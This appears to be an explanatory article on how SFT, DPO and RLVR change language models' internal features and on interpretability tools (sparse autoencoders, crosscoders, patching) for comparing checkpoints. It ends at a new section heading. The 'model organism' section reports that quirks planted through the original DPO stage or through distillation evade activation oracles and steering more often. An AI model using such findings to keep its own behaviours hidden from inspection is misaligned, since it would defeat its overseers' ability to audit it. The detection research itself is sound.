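# How reinforcement learning and preference optimisation change the internal features of language models

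## What are these training methods, and what is a feature?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, they fit the network to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. During post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or a problem solver. They train it to imitate example answers, push it toward answers that people or other models rate above alternatives, and reward answers that pass a program's check. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside such networks, and its tools can compare a model before and after post-training.

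The comparison bears on a dispute over whether post-training teaches a model new abilities or mostly draws out knowledge it gained in pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, defends the second view, an "elicitation theory", but leaves open whether the much longer reinforcement learning runs of recent years also teach new abilities. It is hard to settle this with benchmark scores, because either view could explain a higher score. Looking inside the model might give better evidence.

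### From base model to finished assistant

The usual order is pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimisation, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole run at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The team pretrained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" text rich in maths, code and question answering, and finished with long documents. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, they then ran SFT on about 2.3 million example responses, preference optimisation on a pool of 200,000 response pairs, and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. SFT resembles pretraining on a narrower range of text. It raises the probability of each token in the example response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The later stages also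 lower the probability of bad responses.

Many developers publish only the finished model. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, has no public base model, so outside researchers cannot compare the two. The OLMo and Tülu families include a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the end of every training stage, which is the main reason interpretability papers use them so often. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and releases the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of each. The OLMo 2 release, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents, adds the full pretraining data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can therefore repeat one measurement at every stage and at several model sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, uses the OLMo 2 checkpoints from each stage at 1, 7, 13 and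 32 billion parameters, together with Olmo 3 and Tülu 3.

The stages leave different marks on behaviour, as the scores that Lambert and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 illustrate:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, win rate) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
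| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Preference optimisation nearly tripled the chat score, while RLVR barely changed it. RLVR's largest gain was in school mathematics, where its training prompts included the GSM8K training questions. The average safety score fell at both steps.

Two aspects of these pipelines complicate any before-and-after comparison. First, each stage starts from the previous one, so the differences between a base model and an RLVR model include the effects of SFT and DPO. Second, a modern base model may already have been trained on instruction data and worked reasoning traces, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in midtraining. Finding a "chat" or "reasoning" feature in such a model therefore does not prove that the feature arose from ordinary web text. The Olmo 3 release helps with the first problem because it includes RL-Zero models,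 which are trained with RLVR directly from the base model.

### The objective that the reward methods share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), DPO and the original form of RLVR all start from one objective. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, π₀ for the model at the start of the stage, and r(x,y) for the reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

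E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second penalises drift from π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In a staged pipeline, π₀ is usually the SFT or DPO checkpoint, so the penalty keeps the model near that checkpoint rather than the base model.

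The problem has an exact solution:

π∗(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

To see why, fix a prompt and let Z be the sum of π₀·exp(r/β) over all responses, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then rearranges into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π∗). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π∗. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call the result an "exponential tilt" of the starting distribution, since training reweights the probabilities that were already there.

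Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives weights of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.28, gives new probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. The second response's probability would be only 0.23 with β = 5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1.

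The formula multiplies a response's starting probability, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. But no response actually starts at zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, the softmax function at a language model's output gives every token, and therefore every finite response, a positive probability. Still, a response must be sampled during training to earn a reward, and a correct answer that turns up once in a billion attempts will in practice never be sampled.

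Researchers measure which problems a model is able to solve with pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A model with s = 0.001 on a problem will almost always fail in one attempt but has a 63 per cent chance of solving it in 1,000. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that an RLVR-trained model solved 96 per cent at the first attempt and its starting model 12 per cent, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts per puzzle. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. Success at large k can be weak evidence of ability, because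 a lucky guess at a short answer counts as much as a sound derivation.

The formula describes an optimum, and real runs stop well short of it. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and used β = 0.05 for their final 8-billion-parameter run, so the exponent r/β is 200. At the optimum, the model would almost always answer correctly wherever the starting model had any chance of doing so. The trained model scored 87.6 per cent on GSM8K. Some newer recipes drop the penalty, including those used by Ettinger and colleagues for Olmo 3 and by Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. The tilt formula no longer applies when β = 0, but the starting model still matters because it supplies the responses that training reinforces.

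### Two ways to optimise it: DPO and GRPO

Classical RLHF takes two steps. Developers collect pairs of responses with a label for the better one, fit a reward model to the labels, and then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives

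r(x,y) = β · log[π∗(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But the standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only a difference of rewards: the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

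L = −log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Each log-ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response relative to the starting model. Multiplied by β, it acts as an implicit reward. The margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. The function σ turns this margin into a predicted probability that the label is right, and −log makes the loss larger when that probability is low. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

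The gradient raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with more weight on pairs the model gets more wrong. A pair with a margin of 2 in favour of y⁺ gets a weight of 0.12, while one with the same margin in favour of y⁻ gets 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, it can fall even as y⁺ becomes less likely, as long as the probability of y⁻ falls faster. The loss is also known to favour long responses, so Lambert and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the length of its response.

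Reinforcement learning proper has the model write fresh responses during training. For each one the algorithm needs an advantage, a number for how much better the response did than expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and Tülu 3 used it for RLVR. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

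advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of a response gets the same advantage, and the update raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

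If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, none scores above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the update equals a contrast between the right and the wrong responses, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. The model therefore learns most from an even split. On Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured solve rates, they report that 44 per cent of groups of eight contain only right or only wrong answers. RLVR thus acts mainly on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

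The division by the standard deviation is contested. It makes very hard and very easy prompts count for more than their effect on average accuracy warrants, and Olmo 3 omits it for that reason. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), omitting it gives less weight to questions with a few correct answers and many wrong ones, which are arguably the most instructive. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a prompt with one success in eight has two thirds of the multiplier of an evenly split prompt if the division is kept, and 44 per cent if it is omitted.

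### Where the reward comes from

These formulas are the same whatever r measures. A learned reward model is a network fitted to comparisons, and it suits qualities that have no correct answer. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of explaining opportunity cost, where the score has to reflect clarity, completeness and helpfulness. The reward model approximates human judgement and is reliable only on responses like those in its training data. Optimising the language model too strongly against it leads to responses that score well but read badly. The KL penalty in RLHF exists partly to prevent this.

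A judge model is a general language model instructed to grade responses. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B score chat responses between 0 and 1, in some cases against a reference answer. A rubric lists the grading criteria. For their preference data, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, then used the average to pick chosen and rejected responses. People can inspect the criteria, but the judge model's own biases still affect the scores. In the Olmo 3 reasoning data, the chosen response comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model, so these "preference" pairs don't record a preference that anyone stated.

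A checking program compares a final answer with the known one, runs unit tests on code, or counts the paragraphs when the prompt asked for exactly three. These checks are exact, but they cover nothing else in the response. In Lambert's example of summing the primes below 20, any text that ends in 77 earns the full reward, regardless of the reasoning before it. Even this kind of reward often has several parts; Tülu 3's RLVR runs also subtracted 10 points from any response that failed to end properly.

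The mixture matters because training uses only the total reward. Bhalla and colleagues make this point with the tilt formula. If the reward is a sum of scores for statistically independent properties, each property adds its own term to the log-probability of a response. A property that merely accompanies good answers in the data, such as a cheerful tone, adds a term just as correctness does. However, the formula gives only the effect on whole responses, and many different internal changes could produce the same probabilities.

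### Features, and how researchers find them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so early layers affect the final prediction only through the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

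Interpretability researchers mostly treat the activation vector at each token as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to stand for one recognisable property, such as the text being in French or the speaker apologising. The dot product of the vector with that direction measures how strongly the property is present at that token. This description is approximate, because cyclic properties such as the days of the week seem to need at least two dimensions.

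Single neurons commonly respond to several unrelated things, so neurons and features don't match one to one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are close to it. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Because only a small fraction of features is relevant to any given token, they interfere with each other only a little.

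A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a small network with a wide middle layer, often tens of thousands of units, which researchers train on a model's activations. For an activation x it computes

f = ReLU(W·x + b), and then x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here f lists how strongly each dictionary feature fires, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vectors dᵢ are the feature directions, and b and c are constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total activity in f, so that a few features account for each activation. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages where it fires most.

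The features an SAE finds are a useful but somewhat arbitrary description. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, a different random initialisation can produce a partly different set, and the reconstruction always has some error. An SAE also covers only the activations it was trained on, which is a problem when comparing two models. Crosscoders aim to solve this by learning one dictionary for both models.

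A label rests on correlation, and researchers use other tools to test it. Suppose an SAE has turned up an "apology" direction.

A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations, such as whether the text contains an apology. High accuracy on new text shows that the activations contain this information in a form the probe can read, but the model may not use it.

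Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. If the model starts apologising, the direction can cause apologies. But a large multiple can take the activations far outside their normal range, so the result may be weak evidence of what the direction does in ordinary use.

Ablation removes the direction, for instance by subtracting the activation's component along it. If the apologies stop, they depended on the direction in that setting. Continued apologies are weaker evidence that they didn't depend on it, because other parts of the network may produce them once the direction is gone.

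Activation patching uses two runs of a model, for example one on a customer's complaint and one on a thank-you note. The researcher copies the activation at one layer and position from the complaint run into the thank-you run. If the model then apologises in reply to the thank-you note, the activation at that location carries information that causes the apology. Repeating this across layers and positions helps to map a circuit, the connected components that carry out a computation. Patching the whole vector copies every feature at that location, though, so it is easier to locate an effect than to identify the feature responsible.

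### What it means for a feature to strengthen

Papers on post-training often report that a feature grew stronger, which can refer to several different measurements. The feature may activate on more tokens, or have higher values on the same tokens. Its activations may also stay the same while later layers respond to them more, so the same activation has a larger effect on the output.

How often a feature fires, how strongly it fires and how much it affects the output can change independently, and a single average can hide which one changed. If the apology feature fires on 2 per cent of tokens with a mean value of 3, its average over all tokens is 0.06. That average doubles if the feature starts firing on 4 per cent of tokens, or if its mean value rises to 6 on the original 2 per cent. The first change suggests that the model now detects or plans apologies in new situations, and the second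 that it reacts more strongly in the old ones. An increase in the feature's effect on the output would not change the average. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as steering both models by the same amount and comparing how far the logits move.

Comparisons of features between models also depend on the text used. A post-trained model writes differently from its base model. If it apologises more, an apology feature will fire more often on its output even if the feature itself has not changed. Running both models on identical text removes that difference, but it also leaves out situations that arise only in the trained model's own output. A careful study therefore measures features both on identical text and on each model's own output.

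## How are features compared before and after training?

To find out whether training strengthened a feature, researchers first have to locate that feature in both models. If they train a separate SAE on each model, they can't match features by number, because the numbering is arbitrary. Each feature starts from random values and is then adjusted to capture whatever pattern helps the reconstruction, so feature 2026 might respond to French text in one SAE and to closing brackets in the other.

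Comparing directions instead of numbers helps only partly, because one SAE may split a feature that the other keeps whole, and even two SAEs trained on the same model can differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with different random seeds and separated the features that reappear from those that don't. The stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly fire on rare surface patterns. Although the unstable features don't reappear individually, together they occupy much the same low-dimensional region of activation space in every run. A feature with no match in the second SAE may therefore reflect only a different choice of axes within a region that both models share.

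### One SAE for both models

The simplest way to compare features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the starting model, freeze it, and run the trained model's activations through it. Each feature number then refers to the same direction in both models. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an early test of this approach, also found that an SAE that transfers poorly can be adapted with little training data. Fine-tuning a base-model SAE on 5 million chat activations made it about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

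*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the SAE frozen while fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned Google model, on four separate tasks. The paper correctly argues that any change in the SAE's output must therefore come from the model. However, a frozen SAE has no direction for anything that training added, so a new feature would show up as reconstruction error or as an odd mixture of old features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, analyses this problem for a simplified linear autoencoder. As the model's activations move away from the directions the autoencoder can rebuild, reconstruction gets worse. Retraining the autoencoder repairs the reconstruction but doesn't guarantee that individual features keep their meaning.

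Some methods retrain the SAE. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how to fine-tune it on either the new data or the new model, which helps to separate their effects. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) fits an SAE to every checkpoint, starting each one from the previous SAE. Because activations change only a little between neighbouring checkpoints, this "warm start" should let each feature keep the same index from one SAE to the next.

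Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, instead pooled activations from the starting model and all its reinforcement learning checkpoints, then trained a single SAE per layer on the pool. They first subtracted the pool's mean from each activation and divided by its overall scale. Their SAE was a TopK model, which keeps the k largest feature values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. They then froze it and encoded every checkpoint. If ā(t) is a feature's mean value at checkpoint t and T is the last checkpoint, the feature's drift is

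Δ = ā(T) − ā(0)

A feature that averages 0.02 before training and 0.05 afterwards has a drift of +0.03. Du and colleagues also tracked how often each feature fired.

The pool includes late checkpoints, so the dictionary can learn a direction that appears only during training. But each feature has only one direction, so if training rotates a feature, the SAE may show one feature fading and another growing. The data are also mismatched, because Du and colleagues collected activations at the last token of each prompt but labelled the features by the generated tokens on which they fire.

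### Crosscoders

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and reconstructs both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Write a₀ for the starting model's activation and a₁ for the trained model's. The encoder combines them into one list of feature values:

f = ReLU(W₀·a₀ + W₁·a₁ + b)

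Each feature k has a single value fₖ but two decoder directions, uₖ for the starting model and vₖ for the trained model:

â₀ = Σₖ fₖuₖ + c₀, and â₁ = Σₖ fₖvₖ + c₁

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖a₀ − â₀‖² + ‖a₁ − â₁‖² + λ · Σₖ fₖ(‖uₖ‖ + ‖vₖ‖)

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the trained model's activations, the penalty shrinks uₖ toward zero, since a longer uₖ would raise the cost without reducing the error. The two norms therefore indicate which model uses the feature, and the normalised relative norm (NRN) compares them:

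NRN = ‖vₖ‖ / (‖uₖ‖ + ‖vₖ‖)

If the norm is 3 for the trained model and 1 for the starting model, the score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the feature is weighted toward the trained model. Equal norms give 0.5, which researchers take to mean that both models share the feature. A score near 1 suggests that only the trained model has it, and a score near 0 suggests that only the starting model does.

Cut-offs from different papers are not interchangeable. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) divided the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, norms of 3 and 1 give 0.83 instead of 0.75. They also found larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base version, which raises the scores of shared features.

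The two directions can differ even when the score is 0.5. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, compared a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version of it. The two decoder directions of a shared feature were most often nearly parallel, but some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. The researchers interpret these as features that the two models use differently.

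The numbering problem returns when there are two trained models. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared an SFT model and a reinforcement learning model with their common base model. If they had trained two separate crosscoders, features with the same number would again have had no link between them. They instead trained one crosscoder on all three models, with an encoder and a decoder for each. For each feature, the model attribution score divides each model's decoder norm by the sum of the three norms. Norms of 1, 1 and 2 give scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a fully shared feature scores one third for every model.

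Shi and colleagues attribute each feature most strongly to the model with the highest score, but this can mislead when two scores are close. For example, a feature that scores 0.04 for the base model, 0.47 for SFT and 0.49 for reinforcement learning would be attributed most strongly to reinforcement learning, but the three scores together show that both kinds of training strengthened it.

### Reserving space for differences

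An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoders, but it also reduces the error in two models. If a feature's benefit outweighs its penalty in one model, sharing it doubles the net benefit. When the dictionary is too small to hold every useful feature, a feature that serves only one model must therefore reduce that model's error by more to be included. As a result, these features fire often and mix several concepts. In the Claude comparison, they fired about ten times as often as shared features, which made many of them hard to interpret.

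Mishra-Sharma and colleagues responded by forcing about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to be shared between the models and reducing the sparsity penalty on those features to 10–20 per cent of its normal size. The shared features captured much of what the models have in common. The features that remained exclusive to one model fired less often, and most were interpretable.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves one section for features exclusive to model A, one for features exclusive to model B and one for features they share. It reconstructs model A's activations from only A's section and the shared section, and does the same for B, so the features in A's section have a decoder norm of exactly zero for B. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features most biased toward one of the models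 had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean fully exclusive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. It recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, particularly with small dictionaries, but it generally produced more false positives too. Some were shared concepts placed in the wrong section, and others matched no known concept. They accept the extra false positives because they want to find unknown safety problems, and for that purpose missing a feature is worse than flagging a false one. In a study that counts how many features training added, false positives are as damaging as missed features.

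No one knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers used an indirect test for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to convert a feature's direction from the first model to the second, and steered both models. A judge model then rated how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved sections failed to transfer more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder.

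The researcher chooses the size of the reserved sections, and training the crosscoder tends to fill them even when the two models are similar, so the number of features in a section is poor evidence of how much the model changed. A reserved section may also miss part of the difference between the models. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on a base model and a version trained to call tools. They describe the reserved section as a "filter" that concentrates the most model-specific features, while some information about tool use remains in the shared section.

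### Comparing circuits

SAEs and crosscoders describe what a layer represents. To compare how components pass information to one another, researchers can use edge attribution patching. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the input H of a later component is a sum that includes the output O of every earlier one. The method treats each such connection as an edge and estimates how much the loss would rise if the later component stopped receiving O:

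I(O→H) = −⟨∇L, O⟩

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to H, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The formula treats the loss as approximately linear in H, so changing H to H − O changes the loss by about −⟨∇L, O⟩. For example, with a gradient of (0.2, −0.1) and an output of (1, 3), the dot product is −0.1 and the score is +0.1, so removing that edge should raise the loss by about 0.1.

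Ablating each edge separately would measure its effect directly, but it requires extra runs of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching scores all the edges with one forward and one backward pass. It is less accurate because it uses a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes, and removing a component's entire output may be a large change.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, applied the method to pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning or DPO. Their loss was each model's cross-entropy on the opening part of its own answer. They kept only questions that both models answered correctly with answers of similar length. This avoids comparing a short correct answer with a long failed one, but it excludes problems that only the trained model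 can solve. Each model also processes its own wording, so part of any difference between their scores may come from the text.

### False model-specific features

A crosscoder can label a feature as exclusive to the trained model even though both models have it. Minder and colleagues traced this error to the standard sparsity penalty and described two ways it can happen.

In "complete shrinkage", the penalty removes a feature from the model in which it is weaker. Suppose a feature's value is fixed and its true contribution to a model's activation is s. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty gives a fitted contribution of s − λ/2, or zero when s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model becomes 2.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model becomes 0. The NRN is then 1, even though the base model has a weak version of the feature.

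In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model from other features. The penalty doesn't discourage this. A shared feature with a value of 2 and decoder norms of 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model adds 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. Splitting it into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature adds the same amount, 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with exactly parallel decoder directions.

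They developed a test called latent scaling to catch both errors. For a supposedly chat-only feature, the test finds the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits the base model's reconstruction error. It does the same for the chat model and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near zero means the base model's error contains little trace of the feature, while a high ratio suggests shrinkage. Repeating the calculation with the reconstructions in place of the errors detects decoupling.

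On Gemma 2 2B, a standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, and most of its chat-only features passed. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of tokens and does not directly penalise decoder norms.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding selected chat features to the base model's activations, running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by relative norm. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half reduced the divergence near the start of the response by 50 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the bottom half. For the standard crosscoder, the bottom half reduced the divergence more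 than the top half, so ranking by relative norm did not identify the features that mattered most.

Shi and colleagues use a loss with the standard penalty, so their counts of model-specific features need to be checked with the latent scaling test or replicated with BatchTopK. A feature that passes the test may still not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a feature created during chat training from an older one that now fires in different situations.

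### Chat-template tokens

Template tokens mark where each turn starts and ends in a chat model's input. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 per cent of the chat-only features fire mainly on these tokens, and 67 per cent have at least a third of their activations on them.

Minder and colleagues also replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's, but only at template tokens. This brought the predictions as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly closer. Much of what makes the chat model behave differently therefore passes through a few template tokens. Comparing the models on formatted conversations captures this difference, which plain web text would miss, but some of it may arise because the base model is unfamiliar with these tokens.

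### How much drift comes from retraining the SAE?

Between two checkpoints in a warm-started chain of SAEs, feature directions can move because the model changed or because the SAE was trained further. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper called *Retraining Is the Confound*, isolates the second effect by retraining the starting SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged model. Any movement in this "null step" must come from retraining.

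The release compares the null step with real chains from one SFT run and four PPO runs. At layer 18, for SAEs that set values below a learned threshold to zero, it reports a "share" of 95.1 per cent, or 91.3 per cent after adjusting for dead features, which never fire and so do not move. The release does not define the share, but it appears to be the part of the measured drift that retraining alone reproduces. If so, only about 5 to 9 per cent of the measured drift remains after accounting for retraining.

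These figures come from one layer and one type of SAE, and the authors repeated the SAE training with several seeds but not the fine-tuning. The drift is movement of the SAE's own directions, so the result doesn't mean that fine-tuning barely changed the model. It does mean that feature movement in a warm-started chain is weak evidence that the model changed, unless the study includes a null step.

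### The training method affects what researchers can find

Researchers often test interpretability tools on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show an odd behaviour. Because the researchers already know the behaviour is present, they can check whether a tool reveals it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the result depends on how the model acquired the behaviour.

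Researchers built 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Some models learned their quirk from example conversations, some from synthetic documents that implied it, and some from DPO pairs. For the most realistic version, the researchers added the quirk to OLMo's original DPO data and reran the DPO stage. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

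Even so, the tools' success varied widely. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For essentially every quirk, the models that learned it in their original DPO stage were the hardest or second-hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. The ranking of the other training methods varied by quirk and between OLMo and Gemma. When the team generated new synthetic training data for the submarine quirk, the resulting models showed the quirk as often as before but were generally harder to read.

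Quirks were even harder to find after distillation, in which a fresh model of a different architecture was trained on a quirky model's responses. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3 per cent of cases, compared with 41.1 per cent for directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of ordinary fine-tuning data leaves an easily detected trace in directly trained models but not in distilled ones.

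The experiments used small models and no RLVR, and SAEs gave too little signal to be part of the main results. When a tool finds more changed features after SFT than after reinforcement learning, a common inference is that SFT changed more. The experiments still weaken that inference, because SFT's changes may simply be easier to read. Finding no feature for a behaviour is also poor evidence that training left no internal trace of it.

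### Checks for a claim about changed features

A reported change needs a comparison with chance. For steering, Du and colleagues made this comparison by adding random directions of the same length at the same strength. Matching features between SAEs requires a comparison with random dictionaries, because even a random dictionary contains some direction close to a given feature. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs with different seeds on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. After long training, features had an average cosine of 0.73 with their best match in another SAE, 2.44 times the score of about 0.30 for random dictionaries. The reconstruction error had levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs, so good reconstruction doesn't show that features are reproducible. *Null-Calibrated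 Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise found SAEs whose reconstruction seemed to have converged while their similarity to one another was within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline.

Both the SAE and the model need to be trained with several seeds. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tested crosscoders with three seeds on pretraining checkpoints, which shows how much the results depend on the crosscoder. Only repeating the post-training can separate the effect of a training method from chance variation in a single run. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake models with three data orders and found little variation, but they did not repeat this for the other quirks.

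A large decoder norm is weak evidence that a feature affects a particular task, so an intervention should then show that the feature matters. Bayazit and colleagues estimate, separately at each checkpoint, how ablating a feature changes the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. They then divide the size of the effect at the later checkpoint by the sum of the sizes at both checkpoints. Effects of 0.1 before and 0.3 after give a score of 0.75. Decoder norms of 1 and 3 give the same value, but the score based on effects measures the feature's importance for the task.

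The final test should use prompts that were not used to choose the feature or the steering strength. Shportko and colleagues tried different numbers of features and steering strengths, with 40 prompts per setting, and reported the best result. The best of many noisy scores is likely to overstate the effect on new prompts. Tasks of a different kind are a harder test, because a feature that helps only on problems like those used to select it may be tied to their wording or format. Du and colleagues graded correctness and format separately. With a single score that required both, a feature that only makes the model put its answer inside the expected tags could be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

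## What does direct preference optimisation change inside a model?

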